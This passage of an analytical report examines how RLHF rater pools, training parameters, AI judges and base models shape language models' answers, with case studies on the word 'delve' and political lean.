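Xu and Jurgens cite research in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that such ratings may not express preferences at all. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on raters' judgements.) The researchers found one person in the PRISM data who rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

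PluriHarms is a dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various requests. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. There were only three such pairs of requests, so the rate may not apply elsewhere, but that person's two ratings seem unlikely to reflect a stable opinion.

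In the study's best-known result, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. The abstract mentions two datasets, but both numbers come from PluriHarms alone, and the details support a weaker claim.

The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If both halves gave equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half that, 6.6 points.

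To count changed verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority's view, with ratings above or below 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of PluriHarms's 150 requests (about 11%), and draws from the inconsistent half changed 11. The published 18.6% is close to the two counts combined, which suggests that it also includes the effect of removing the consistent raters. Removing half the raters at random would be a useful comparison, because that would probably also change some verdicts near the dividing line.

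The measure of inconsistency is also indirect. It compares the spread of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, with the spread across random sets of that person's ratings. A rater who gives 10 to a request for advice on supporting a friend who self-harms and 95 to a request for methods is making a sensible distinction, but it widens the spread within the theme and makes the rater look less consistent than someone who gives 95 to both. This may partly explain why the consistent raters also gave higher harm ratings, which the researchers interpret as a bias towards permissiveness among the inconsistent ones.

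Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict which raters would be inconsistent, and this may be the more useful finding for outsiders. Age, sex, race, education, income, politics and several psychological traits together explained almost none of the differences in consistency between 97 raters. Neither a lab nor an outsider with full figures on the composition of the lab's raters could therefore use demographics to identify the inconsistent ones.

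A lab can look for strictness, drift and inconsistency in its raters' judgements. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected judgements of AI-generated images, researchers automatically flagged raters for five patterns of behaviour, including high inconsistency. They then reviewed the flagged raters by hand and considered whether the inconsistencies had a reasonable explanation. Manual review is safer than automatic removal because some apparent contradictions are careful distinctions. If a lab counts its raters before a check like this, its figures on who the raters are will include people whose ratings it discarded.

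## How training turns ratings into model behaviour

Suppose the hypothetical lab has discarded its inconsistent raters. Everyone left in group A prefers the answer that recommends a higher minimum wage, and everyone left in group B prefers the two-sided answer. Group A supplies 60% of the ratings, so 60% of the ratings favour the recommendation. Even with such a clear link between the pool and the data, the finished model might recommend an increase almost every time or only about a quarter of the time, depending on how the lab trains it and how it behaved before this training.

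### From a 60% preference to an answer

If reinforcement learning ran to completion, the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model would balance at a known result. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write it in a form equivalent to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function. The number β sets how strongly training follows the reward. The formula also applies to direct preference optimization.

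The Bradley–Terry model turns the raters' 60/40 split into a gap between the two answers' rewards. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.405. For two answers, the formula then simplifies to

odds after tuning = odds before tuning × (odds among the ratings)^β

The same raters can produce models that lean in opposite directions, depending on β and on how often the model gave each answer to begin with. If the model started out giving the two answers equally often and β is 5, the odds of it recommending an increase become 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, so it does so 88% of the time. If it started out favouring the two-sided answer by four to one and β is 1, the odds become 0.25 × 1.5, or 0.375, and it recommends an increase 27% of the time.

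The next table adds more starting points and shows what happens if the lab reverses the pool so that only 40% of the ratings favour the recommendation.

| Recommendation's share before tuning | β | Share after tuning, 60/40 pool | Share after tuning, 40/60 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 20% | 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 20% | 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 80% | 1 | 86% | 73% |
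| 80% | 5 | 97% | 35% |

Reversing the pool always moves the model in the expected direction, but by anywhere from about 13 points to more than 75. When the model starts at 80% and β is 1, it mostly recommends an increase whichever group is larger.

Outsiders who find a lab's β in a technical paper should check whether the paper multiplies or divides the reward by it. This report multiplies, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), like many other works, divides, so a β of 5 in this report would be 0.2 in the survey.

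The formula also describes an idealised case. Labs can stop training before it reaches the balance point, and reward models make mistakes. Real models choose among a huge number of possible answers, and the lab may never have collected a rating on this question. The formula is still useful because it shows that the raters' split is only one of three numbers that determine the result.

### How a narrow majority grows

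If the lab dropped the penalty, the size of the majority would no longer affect the model's answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers, where 51% of raters prefer the first and 49% prefer the second. A perfectly accurate reward model gives the first answer a slightly higher reward. A language model that only maximizes reward will then give the first answer every time, and the 49% of ratings for the second will have no effect on what it writes.

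A weak penalty has nearly the same effect. Xiao and colleagues experimented with three penalty strengths, equivalent to a β of 1, 2 and 10 in the formula above. At 10, the weakest of these penalties, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would give the recommendation 98% of the time if raters split 60/40 in its favour.

A strong penalty protects the minority from this, but it also preserves any lean the model already had. Xiao and colleagues show that the lean persists even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In the extreme case, a model that almost never gave an answer before tuning will almost never give it afterwards, however many raters like it. They call the near-disappearance of a minority's preferences "preference collapse".

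To see how common such extremes are, they had two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, each write pairs of answers to the same prompts. In most pairs, the model before reinforcement learning gave one answer a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. This evidence is weaker than it looks because these are probabilities of exact wordings. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long answer is far less probable than a short one even if the model often takes the long answer's position in other words. Bias depends on the total probability of all the wordings that recommend an increase, which may be nowhere near 0 or 1.

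Xiao and colleagues also propose a different penalty, which would in theory make a model's answers match the raters' split. If raters preferred one answer 60/40, the model would give it 60% of the time. In their experiments, the penalty reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. These results don't show whether a chatbot should vary its answer on the minimum wage from one user to the next in proportion to its raters' opinions.

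A lab can exaggerate a majority preference before training starts by having several people judge each pair of answers and keeping only the majority's choice. A preference that 60% of raters hold will be the majority's choice about 65% of the time with three people per pair, and about 85% of the time with 25. The reward model then learns a stronger preference than the raters had.

### When there are more than two answers

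When there are several possible answers, a reward model can rank the one that most raters prefer below another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often raters prefer it to the others, averaged over all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

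Suppose the hypothetical lab's model sometimes refuses to discuss the minimum wage, so raters compare three kinds of answer.

| | Group A (60% of ratings) | Group B (40% of ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Recommendation | Two-sided answer |
| Middle | Two-sided answer | Refusal |
| Worst | Refusal | Recommendation |

The recommendation wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, so its Borda count is 60%. The two-sided answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the recommendation and all of those with the refusal, so its Borda count is 70%. The reward model therefore scores the two-sided answer highest. If the lab stopped including refusals, the recommendation would score highest.

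So which answer the reward model favours can depend on another answer that nobody ranks first. An outsider who knew that A supplied 60% of the ratings and what A's members wanted would still wrongly predict which answer that would be, unless they also knew which answers the lab had asked people to compare.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone in A pretended to prefer the refusal to the two-sided answer, the two-sided answer's count would fall from 70% to 40% and the recommendation would win. Ordinary raters are unlikely to coordinate like this, and a lab's quality checks might catch it if they did, but it would be easier for a few raters with strong views who each contribute many ratings.

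Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority avoid a minor annoyance, but poorer students could miss information they need to afford college.

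Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points, yet the answer without it wins 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Figures on the raters' composition would be valuable here, because an outsider who learned that only a fifth of the raters had low incomes would know to check how the chatbot answers questions about financial aid.

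Raters' identity and their instructions are both examples of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that influences the ratings but isn't given to the reward model. In Anthropic's public dataset, some comparisons come from people whom Anthropic asked to choose the more helpful answer, and others from people it asked to choose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, the model trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. The combined model's compromise came from pooling the two sets of ratings without labelling which was which, not from any instruction to raters to balance the two goals.

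The researchers also built a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. The range was wider for the combined data, so a lab can detect that its ratings conflict without knowing anything about the people who gave them. Choosing answers by the bottom of that range cut one version's preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%. This is another technical choice that could change a model's behaviour even if its raters stayed the same.

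### An experiment that changed both the raters and the method

Ali and colleagues tuned seven models on contrasting groups' ratings, and also tuned them on the same ratings processed in different ways. The answers that participants rated came from a small model without safety training. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, which produced a wide variety of answers.

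Each participant scored five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 answers had about three raters each, and raters disagreed on roughly 85% of them. The researchers used the ratings to tune the models by direct preference optimization. They then had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, score the tuned models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

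The table compares how the groups rated with how the models tuned on their ratings behaved.

| Groups | Difference in the ratings | Difference in the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating | Models tuned on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives had 27% higher odds of giving a higher emotional-awareness rating | Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness |
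| White and Black participants | Black participants had 44% higher odds of giving a higher emotional-awareness rating | Models tuned on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness |

In the experiment, conservatives gave higher marks for emotional awareness, but training on their ratings produced a less emotionally aware model. The same reversal occurred with Black participants. An outsider could therefore predict the wrong direction of change even from separate ratings for each group, which are far more informative than composition figures.

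One possible reason is that generous raters approve more answers that show little awareness of the user's feelings, so the model learns a lower standard. This would also fit the toxicity result, where models tuned on the stricter group's ratings were less toxic. Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness match the judgments of white and liberal participants more closely, which would favour models tuned on those participants' ratings. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

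The two groups in each pair supplied equal numbers of ratings, so a difference in quantity did not cause these results. But the sets were small, with 690 ratings of emotional awareness from 138 Black participants and 1,040 from 208 conservatives. The agreement among the seven models suggests that the result does not depend on which model the researchers used. But all seven learned from the same ratings, and another 138 people might have produced a different result. Tuning models on ratings from two random halves of one group would show how large a difference chance alone can make.

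The contrasts are also more extreme than any change a lab is likely to make, because each pool contains only one group. If the effect is proportional to a group's share of the pool, raising that share from 60% to 90% would change these scores by only 0.010 to 0.015.

#### Scales and disagreements

Ali and colleagues then kept the whole pool and changed how they processed its toxicity ratings. The number of labels in this table is an estimate based on the dataset's size and the rate of disagreement.

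| Treatment of the ratings | Labels left | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | about 5,500 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | about 1,760 | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | about 1,760 | 0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | about 1,760 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | 0.039 |

Models tuned on every rating and models tuned on the majority's rating differ by 0.084, more than twice the difference between models tuned on women's ratings and those tuned on men's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information and that discarding it weakens the training.

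However, they do not report equalizing the amount of data in this test. Requiring unanimity discards roughly 95% of the labels, which alone might explain why it did so badly. Quantity can't explain everything, since averaging did much better than majority voting and seems to leave as many labels. But averaging also removes the disagreement, by reducing each answer's ratings to a single number, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The results therefore don't show that preserving disagreement helped.

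Majority voting may have suited these data badly. Each answer had about three raters choosing among five possible ratings, so often no two raters agreed. The researchers broke such ties at random, which would explain why majority voting did little better than picking one rater. A lab with 25 raters per answer might get a very different result.

The rating scale mattered less. The five-point scale cut toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a two-point scale by 0.198. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings, and the two-point version had less data because it left out everyone who had answered "neutral". The 0.044 gap between the longest and shortest scales is about as large as the differences between rater groups.

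The training method made a larger difference. When the researchers tuned models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization cut toxicity by 0.159, while Group Relative Policy Optimization, a form of reinforcement learning, cut it by only 0.020. Direct preference optimization cut toxicity more, by 0.243, when the researchers used toxicity ratings alone.

All of these numbers depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with those scores 85% of the time on average. Random scoring errors would mostly cancel out over many answers, but a consistent bias toward some group's style would not. The prompts were all about gender, and the participants lived in only two countries.

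The models had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and lacked the usual safety training, which left plenty of toxicity to remove. Two of the seven models did about as well as random guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Effects on a large model that rarely produces toxic text could be much smaller. The experiment did not measure effects on political answers, which could be larger or smaller.

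### What the base model contributes

The old probability and the reward in the training formula are not fully separate. The old probability comes from the base model and the reward reflects the raters' judgments, but developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on ratings, so it may keep some of that model's tendencies.

Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models. They had each reward model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, members of the team compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same ratings. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

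In the new study, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma group ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. This pattern held across 54 versions of the question. It reversed when the question asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference before any training on preferences.

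To test whether ratings would remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never disappeared. With a different dataset, more data helped, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the difference.

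The hypothetical lab's 100,000 ratings would be close to that threshold if all of them were comparisons. But the threshold may not apply to other models or other values. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons. The researchers also found a striking gap between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had used a method designed to preserve the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too, so this result doesn't show that ordinary training would fail to close the gap with that much data.

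The study mostly measured one-word answers, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is not a political position. When the researchers trained their own reward models, they adjusted only a small set of added parameters. A lab that retrained the whole model might erase more of the difference. Still, two labs with the same composition figures could buy identical ratings from identical raters and end up with reward models that reward different values.

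The base model also limits what raters can express, because it (or a lightly tuned version of it) usually writes the answers they compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. Existing methods of collecting comparisons used candidate answers that were too alike for training to learn how people's preferences differ. If two answers about the minimum wage each present both sides, members of A and B can't record that they disagree about raising it. In the study, prompting the model for deliberately different answers greatly improved how well training could learn the range of people's preferences.

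Training can pass on a group's values when the data reflect them clearly. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a dataset built from an international survey of values. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged responses from models tuned on it to be more representative of their national values. But the dataset was designed to steer models towards particular countries' values. Raters' national values have much less chance to show when a lab collects general ratings of helpfulness.

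### When AI systems do the rating

Human raters have even less influence when the lab takes some of its ratings from AI systems. In constitutional AI, for example, a model judges answers against written principles. An AI judge can produce far more ratings than a person can, and the lab can change its instructions by editing a document instead of retraining people.

Suppose the hypothetical lab adds an AI judge with a principle that favours balance, and the judge picks the recommendation 10% of the time. The table shows the share of all ratings that would favour the recommendation, assuming people and the judge rate the same kinds of answers.

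| Ratings that come from people | 60/40 pool | 40/60 pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 35% | 25% |
| 10% | 15% | 13% |

Once the judge supplies more than a fifth of the ratings, most ratings favour the two-sided answer even with the 60/40 pool. When people supply only a tenth, reversing the pool changes the total by two percentage points, while the wording of the principle could change it by far more. Ali and colleagues warn that fixing principles in advance this way risks enforcing a narrow set of values.

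Human raters can have a large influence on a model even when they supply only a small share of the ratings. The AI judge may have been trained on ratings from an earlier group of people, and it could then apply their habits to millions of new answers. The raters who matter most may therefore have worked on an older model, and figures about the current pool would not include them. The lab could also assign people to the most contested topics and leave routine comparisons to the judge. An outsider who knew only the overall share would then underestimate the raters' effect on the answers that attract accusations of bias.

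Anthropic uses both written principles and human raters to develop its models. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, Anthropic says that it aimed the later stages of training at the values in Claude's constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. It also says that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

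Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, follows the European Union's template. It lists preference data among the types of training content, along with user feedback, data from employees' use of internal models and AI-generated data, which were or may be used in training. It does not state whether any of the AI-generated data were ratings, or how much each source contributed. Even if outsiders had complete figures on the composition of Anthropic's crowd workforce, they could not tell which row of the table above comes closest to describing Claude.

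## Two attempts to trace a model's habits back to its raters

Some outsiders have instead started from a habit in a model's answers and looked for raters who might explain it. One well-known attempt concerns the word "delve", and another concerns political lean. The models involved are now obsolete, but outsiders could apply the same reasoning to a current one.

### "Delve" and Nigerian English

By early 2024, readers had noticed that ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than people did. In April, the journalist Alex Hern wrote in the *Guardian* that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He argued that workers in Africa had supplied training examples in their own English, so the model wrote "slightly like an African". Ugwuanyi (2026) quotes and disputes this explanation in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies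 in World Englishes*.

This explanation can be right only if Nigerian raters worked on ChatGPT and "delve" is more common in their English. They must also have passed the word on to the model, either by writing it in sample answers or by preferring answers that contained it.

Outsiders cannot confirm the first condition because the raters' identities aren't public, as Juzek and Ward (2024) point out in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, but these workers weren't Nigerian, and their task was different from choosing the better-written answer. None of the nineteen InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey was Nigerian, though about 21 others didn't answer.

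#### Is the word commoner in Nigeria?

Juzek and Ward identified 21 words, including "delve", that had surged in medical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT overused. They looked for these words in the International Corpus of English, which samples English from many countries, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety. But most of the national samples contain only about a million words. A word that people use three times per million words could easily appear from zero to seven times in a sample that size. According to *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs*, a page on a website that hosts much larger collections, virtually none of its comparisons between countries would be possible with a corpus that small.

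*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) gives the opposite impression, using the written Nigerian part of the same corpus. Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words and found "delve" about four times as common in the Nigerian text as in a sample of American English. However, the Nigerian count was five pairs out of about 400,000. Those five may represent only three uses, since a word usually forms one pair with the word before it and another with the word after it.

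In a large collection of online news, Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" was most frequent in parts of Asia such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and that neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence does not support Hern's claim. But Hern wrote about business English, not news. He also compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigeria could rank well above Britain while ranking below Malaysia.

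Some informal testimony also supports Hern. When the American investor Paul Graham called "delve" a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before AI. The second condition is therefore plausible, but nobody has established it. The Asian figures also create a new problem for the argument, because labs hire raters in Asia too, and an outsider with the news data could have made the same argument about Indians.

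#### Did raters prefer it?

There is better evidence that the habit came from somewhere in tuning. Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write abstracts, and "delves" appeared in them 183 times per million words, compared with 0.3 in human-written medical abstracts and 0.5 on Wikipedia. A difference that large is hard to explain by the documents in the base model's training data.

In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model continue about 9,850 medical abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 times for the base version. Of 32 words that researchers had already identified as typical of AI writing, 28 were more common in the tuned version. But tuning involves sample answers and safety training as well as ratings, so this evidence points to tuning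 as a whole rather than to the raters specifically.

Juzek and Ward then imitated the rating process. They recruited 400 people from countries in the global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length about the same research, one of which contained many more of the words that tuning had made more common. The researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

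That result could be due to chance. The main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. The researchers also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts. They report a tiny p-value, but it comes from testing the preference against zero rather than against 50%, which would be an even split. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split.

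A real preference of that size could still matter, because training can enlarge it. The formula in the previous section multiplies the reward by β. With a β of 10 (0.1 in papers that divide by β instead), a model that initially wrote both versions equally often would write the preferred one 72% of the time after training.

Juzek and Ward had removed every abstract containing "delve" because people had become suspicious of the word, so the experiment could not test the claim about it. In their 2024 study, 201 participants in India rejected abstracts that opened with "delve" about 58% of the time, perhaps for that reason. Participants may have been suspicious of "nuanced" too, since abstracts containing many of the favoured words won only 46.6% of the time when "nuanced" was among them. None of this shows what raters liked in 2022, before the public began to associate such words with ChatGPT.

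The 2025 experiment also had no comparison group from the United States or Britain, so it can't show whether a rater's variety of English makes a difference. Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. The first is that raters tend to be young, and most of these words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT. The second is that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, hurried Americans might do the same, and the time allowed for each rating would matter more than the rater's country.

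#### A natural experiment

Chooi looked for a case in which Nigerian raters had left. In March 2024 the data-labelling company Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Nigeria. Meta released Llama 2 eight months before the closure and Llama 3.1 four months after it. Chooi compared each model's use of word pairs with samples of Nigerian and American English, scoring the difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

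| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Tuning took both models further from both Nigerian and American English. Chooi describes the tuned Llama 2 as having moved towards Nigerian English, but it only moved less far from the Nigerian sample than from the American one. The tuned Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", which Chooi links to the formality of Nigerian English.

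The changes in the last column are small, and a comparison of two models can't show how much such changes would vary by chance. Meta may also have changed its sample answers or its rubric between the two releases. There is also no record of Nigerians working on Llama 2. Chooi infers that they did from how widely AI companies used Scale AI and from Meta's later purchase of 49% of the company.

The tuned Llama 3.1 used "delve" more than the tuned Llama 2 did, with 12 word pairs compared with 7 in similar amounts of text. Chooi notes that the increase over the base model was smaller for Llama 3.1, sixfold compared with eightfold for Llama 2, and sensibly considers the counts too small to support a conclusion either way.

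Starting from one memorable word also makes it easy to find a group of raters that fits. Ugwuanyi notes that "delve" came only ninth in one list of ChatGPT's favourite words, behind "explore", "captivate" and "tapestry", which prompted no similar theory about Nigeria. The habit also changed between models. In Juzek and Ward's tests, "delves" fell to 23 uses per million words in the later GPT-4o mini, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365.

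The explanation has nevertheless spread to other habits. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says human feedback is probably the decisive reason models overuse emphatic self-correction, as in "not a setback but an opportunity". It acknowledges that it extrapolates from research on single words and did not compare base models with tuned ones.

### Political lean

The second attempt had far more data about opinions, but no more about the raters. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each option, and compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For each question,

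similarity = 1 − (average distance between the two sets of answers ÷ greatest possible distance)

The distance is the number of steps along the scale that one set of answers would have to move to match the other. So if everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" scores higher than one that answers "not at all".

The base models were most similar to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, well-educated and well-off people. The table compares an early OpenAI base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, a tuned model from 2022, and the two may have differed in more than tuning.

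| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

Tuning made the model less similar to every group, but the drop was smallest for liberals. One reason for the drop is that the tuned model usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while real groups are divided. For example, its answers approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which is more uniform than actual Democrats. On religion, the tuned model was closest to conservatives. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, so tuning on human feedback does not always produce this shift.

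Santurkar and colleagues write that the groups OpenAI's tuned models resembled "line up with" the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young people with degrees. They add in a footnote that they can't draw conclusions about who the raters were, because the people and data behind OpenAI's commercial models aren't public.

That caution is justified, and even the resemblance is weak. OpenAI's survey reported nothing about politics or income, so the findings about liberals and the well-off can't be compared with it. The 60 groups were all American, but most of the contractors who answered the survey were not. Santurkar and colleagues also connect the models' poor match with older Americans' opinions to the near-absence of contractors over 65. But the base models, which no raters had yet influenced, also matched those opinions poorly.

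#### A lean without political ratings

A reward model can acquire a political lean even if nobody rates a political answer. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. They first scored the statements with three open reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

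Left-leaning raters could explain that result on its own. But Fulay and colleagues also found a preference for left-leaning statements in new reward models that they trained to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of facts, from school science to common knowledge, and three sizes of base model from one family. The left-leaning preference appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations and was usually stronger in larger models.

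The researchers tested two possible explanations for the lean. The first was explicitly political material in the datasets. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and before training, they had removed what they found. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones shared some feature of style, such as more negative words. A simple model that could learn only from short sequences of words reproduced the lean on one dataset, but not on the other three.

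It is still unclear what caused the lean. The base models may already have associated left-leaning statements with truth, or the facts chosen may have favoured positions that the left holds more often. Training the same models to prefer the false statements would help separate these explanations, because a lean that came from the choice of facts should then reverse.

The lean also varied by topic. It was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but both kinds of reward model preferred right-leaning statements about tax. On the minimum wage, the regression estimates imply almost no lean in the models trained to prefer true statements, while those trained on human preferences favoured left-leaning statements. This learned preference for truth is therefore a better rival explanation for some political answers than for others.

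#### What newer measurements add

Most tests of later models have also found a left lean. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), every model tested came out economically left and socially libertarian on the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes a 2025 test of leading models on 2,500 political statements. All of them scored left of centre, and Claude Opus 4 came closest to neutral. The paper also cites research in which a model's lean changed with the language of the question, and it criticizes the field for relying on questionnaires designed for people. That criticism still seems to apply, since the 2026 results for GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the style instructions.

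None of these measurements identifies the cause. *The Hidden Bias* suggests that it is training data, partly because models from different companies lean the same way. Similar rubrics, or raters from the same vendors, could also explain the similarity. OpenAI's 2025 account of political bias in its own models covers how often the bias appears and what form it takes, but doesn't trace it to raters.

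A lean may also appear at different stages in different models. Among the OpenAI models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, the liberal lean appeared only in the tuned ones. In the open models that Ceron and colleagues studied, it was mostly present before tuning. They also found that about 2.3% of the sample answers used to tune one of these models, OLMo 3, leaned left and 0.4% leaned right. Such answers could strengthen a lean before any rater compares two replies.

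### Observations that would separate the causes

Several causes could produce either habit, and they could act together. The table gives a result that would point to each one.

| Possible cause | "Delve" | Political lean |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The base model already overuses the word in the same kind of writing | The base model already leans the same way on the same test |
| Sample answers | Use of the word jumps after the model learns from sample answers, before any ratings | The lean appears at that same stage |
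| Rubric | The same raters stop preferring the word when the lab tells them to ignore style | The same raters choose differently when the lab changes its rule on balance |
| Choice of prompts | A copy tuned on fewer essay prompts, with the same raters and rubric, uses the word less | A copy tuned on a different mix of topics, with the same raters and rubric, leans less |
| Raters | Nigerian raters choose answers with the word more often than others judging the same answers, and a copy tuned without their ratings uses it less | Liberal and conservative raters choose differently between the same answers, and changing their shares changes the lean |

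Outsiders can make the first two comparisons for OLMo 3 because its developers have released versions from intermediate stages of training. For a commercial model, outsiders would need the lab's ratings or its help with retraining to make the remaining comparisons.

OpenAI has done this kind of investigation for a different verbal habit. After it released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward designed for that personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same tasks without those words.

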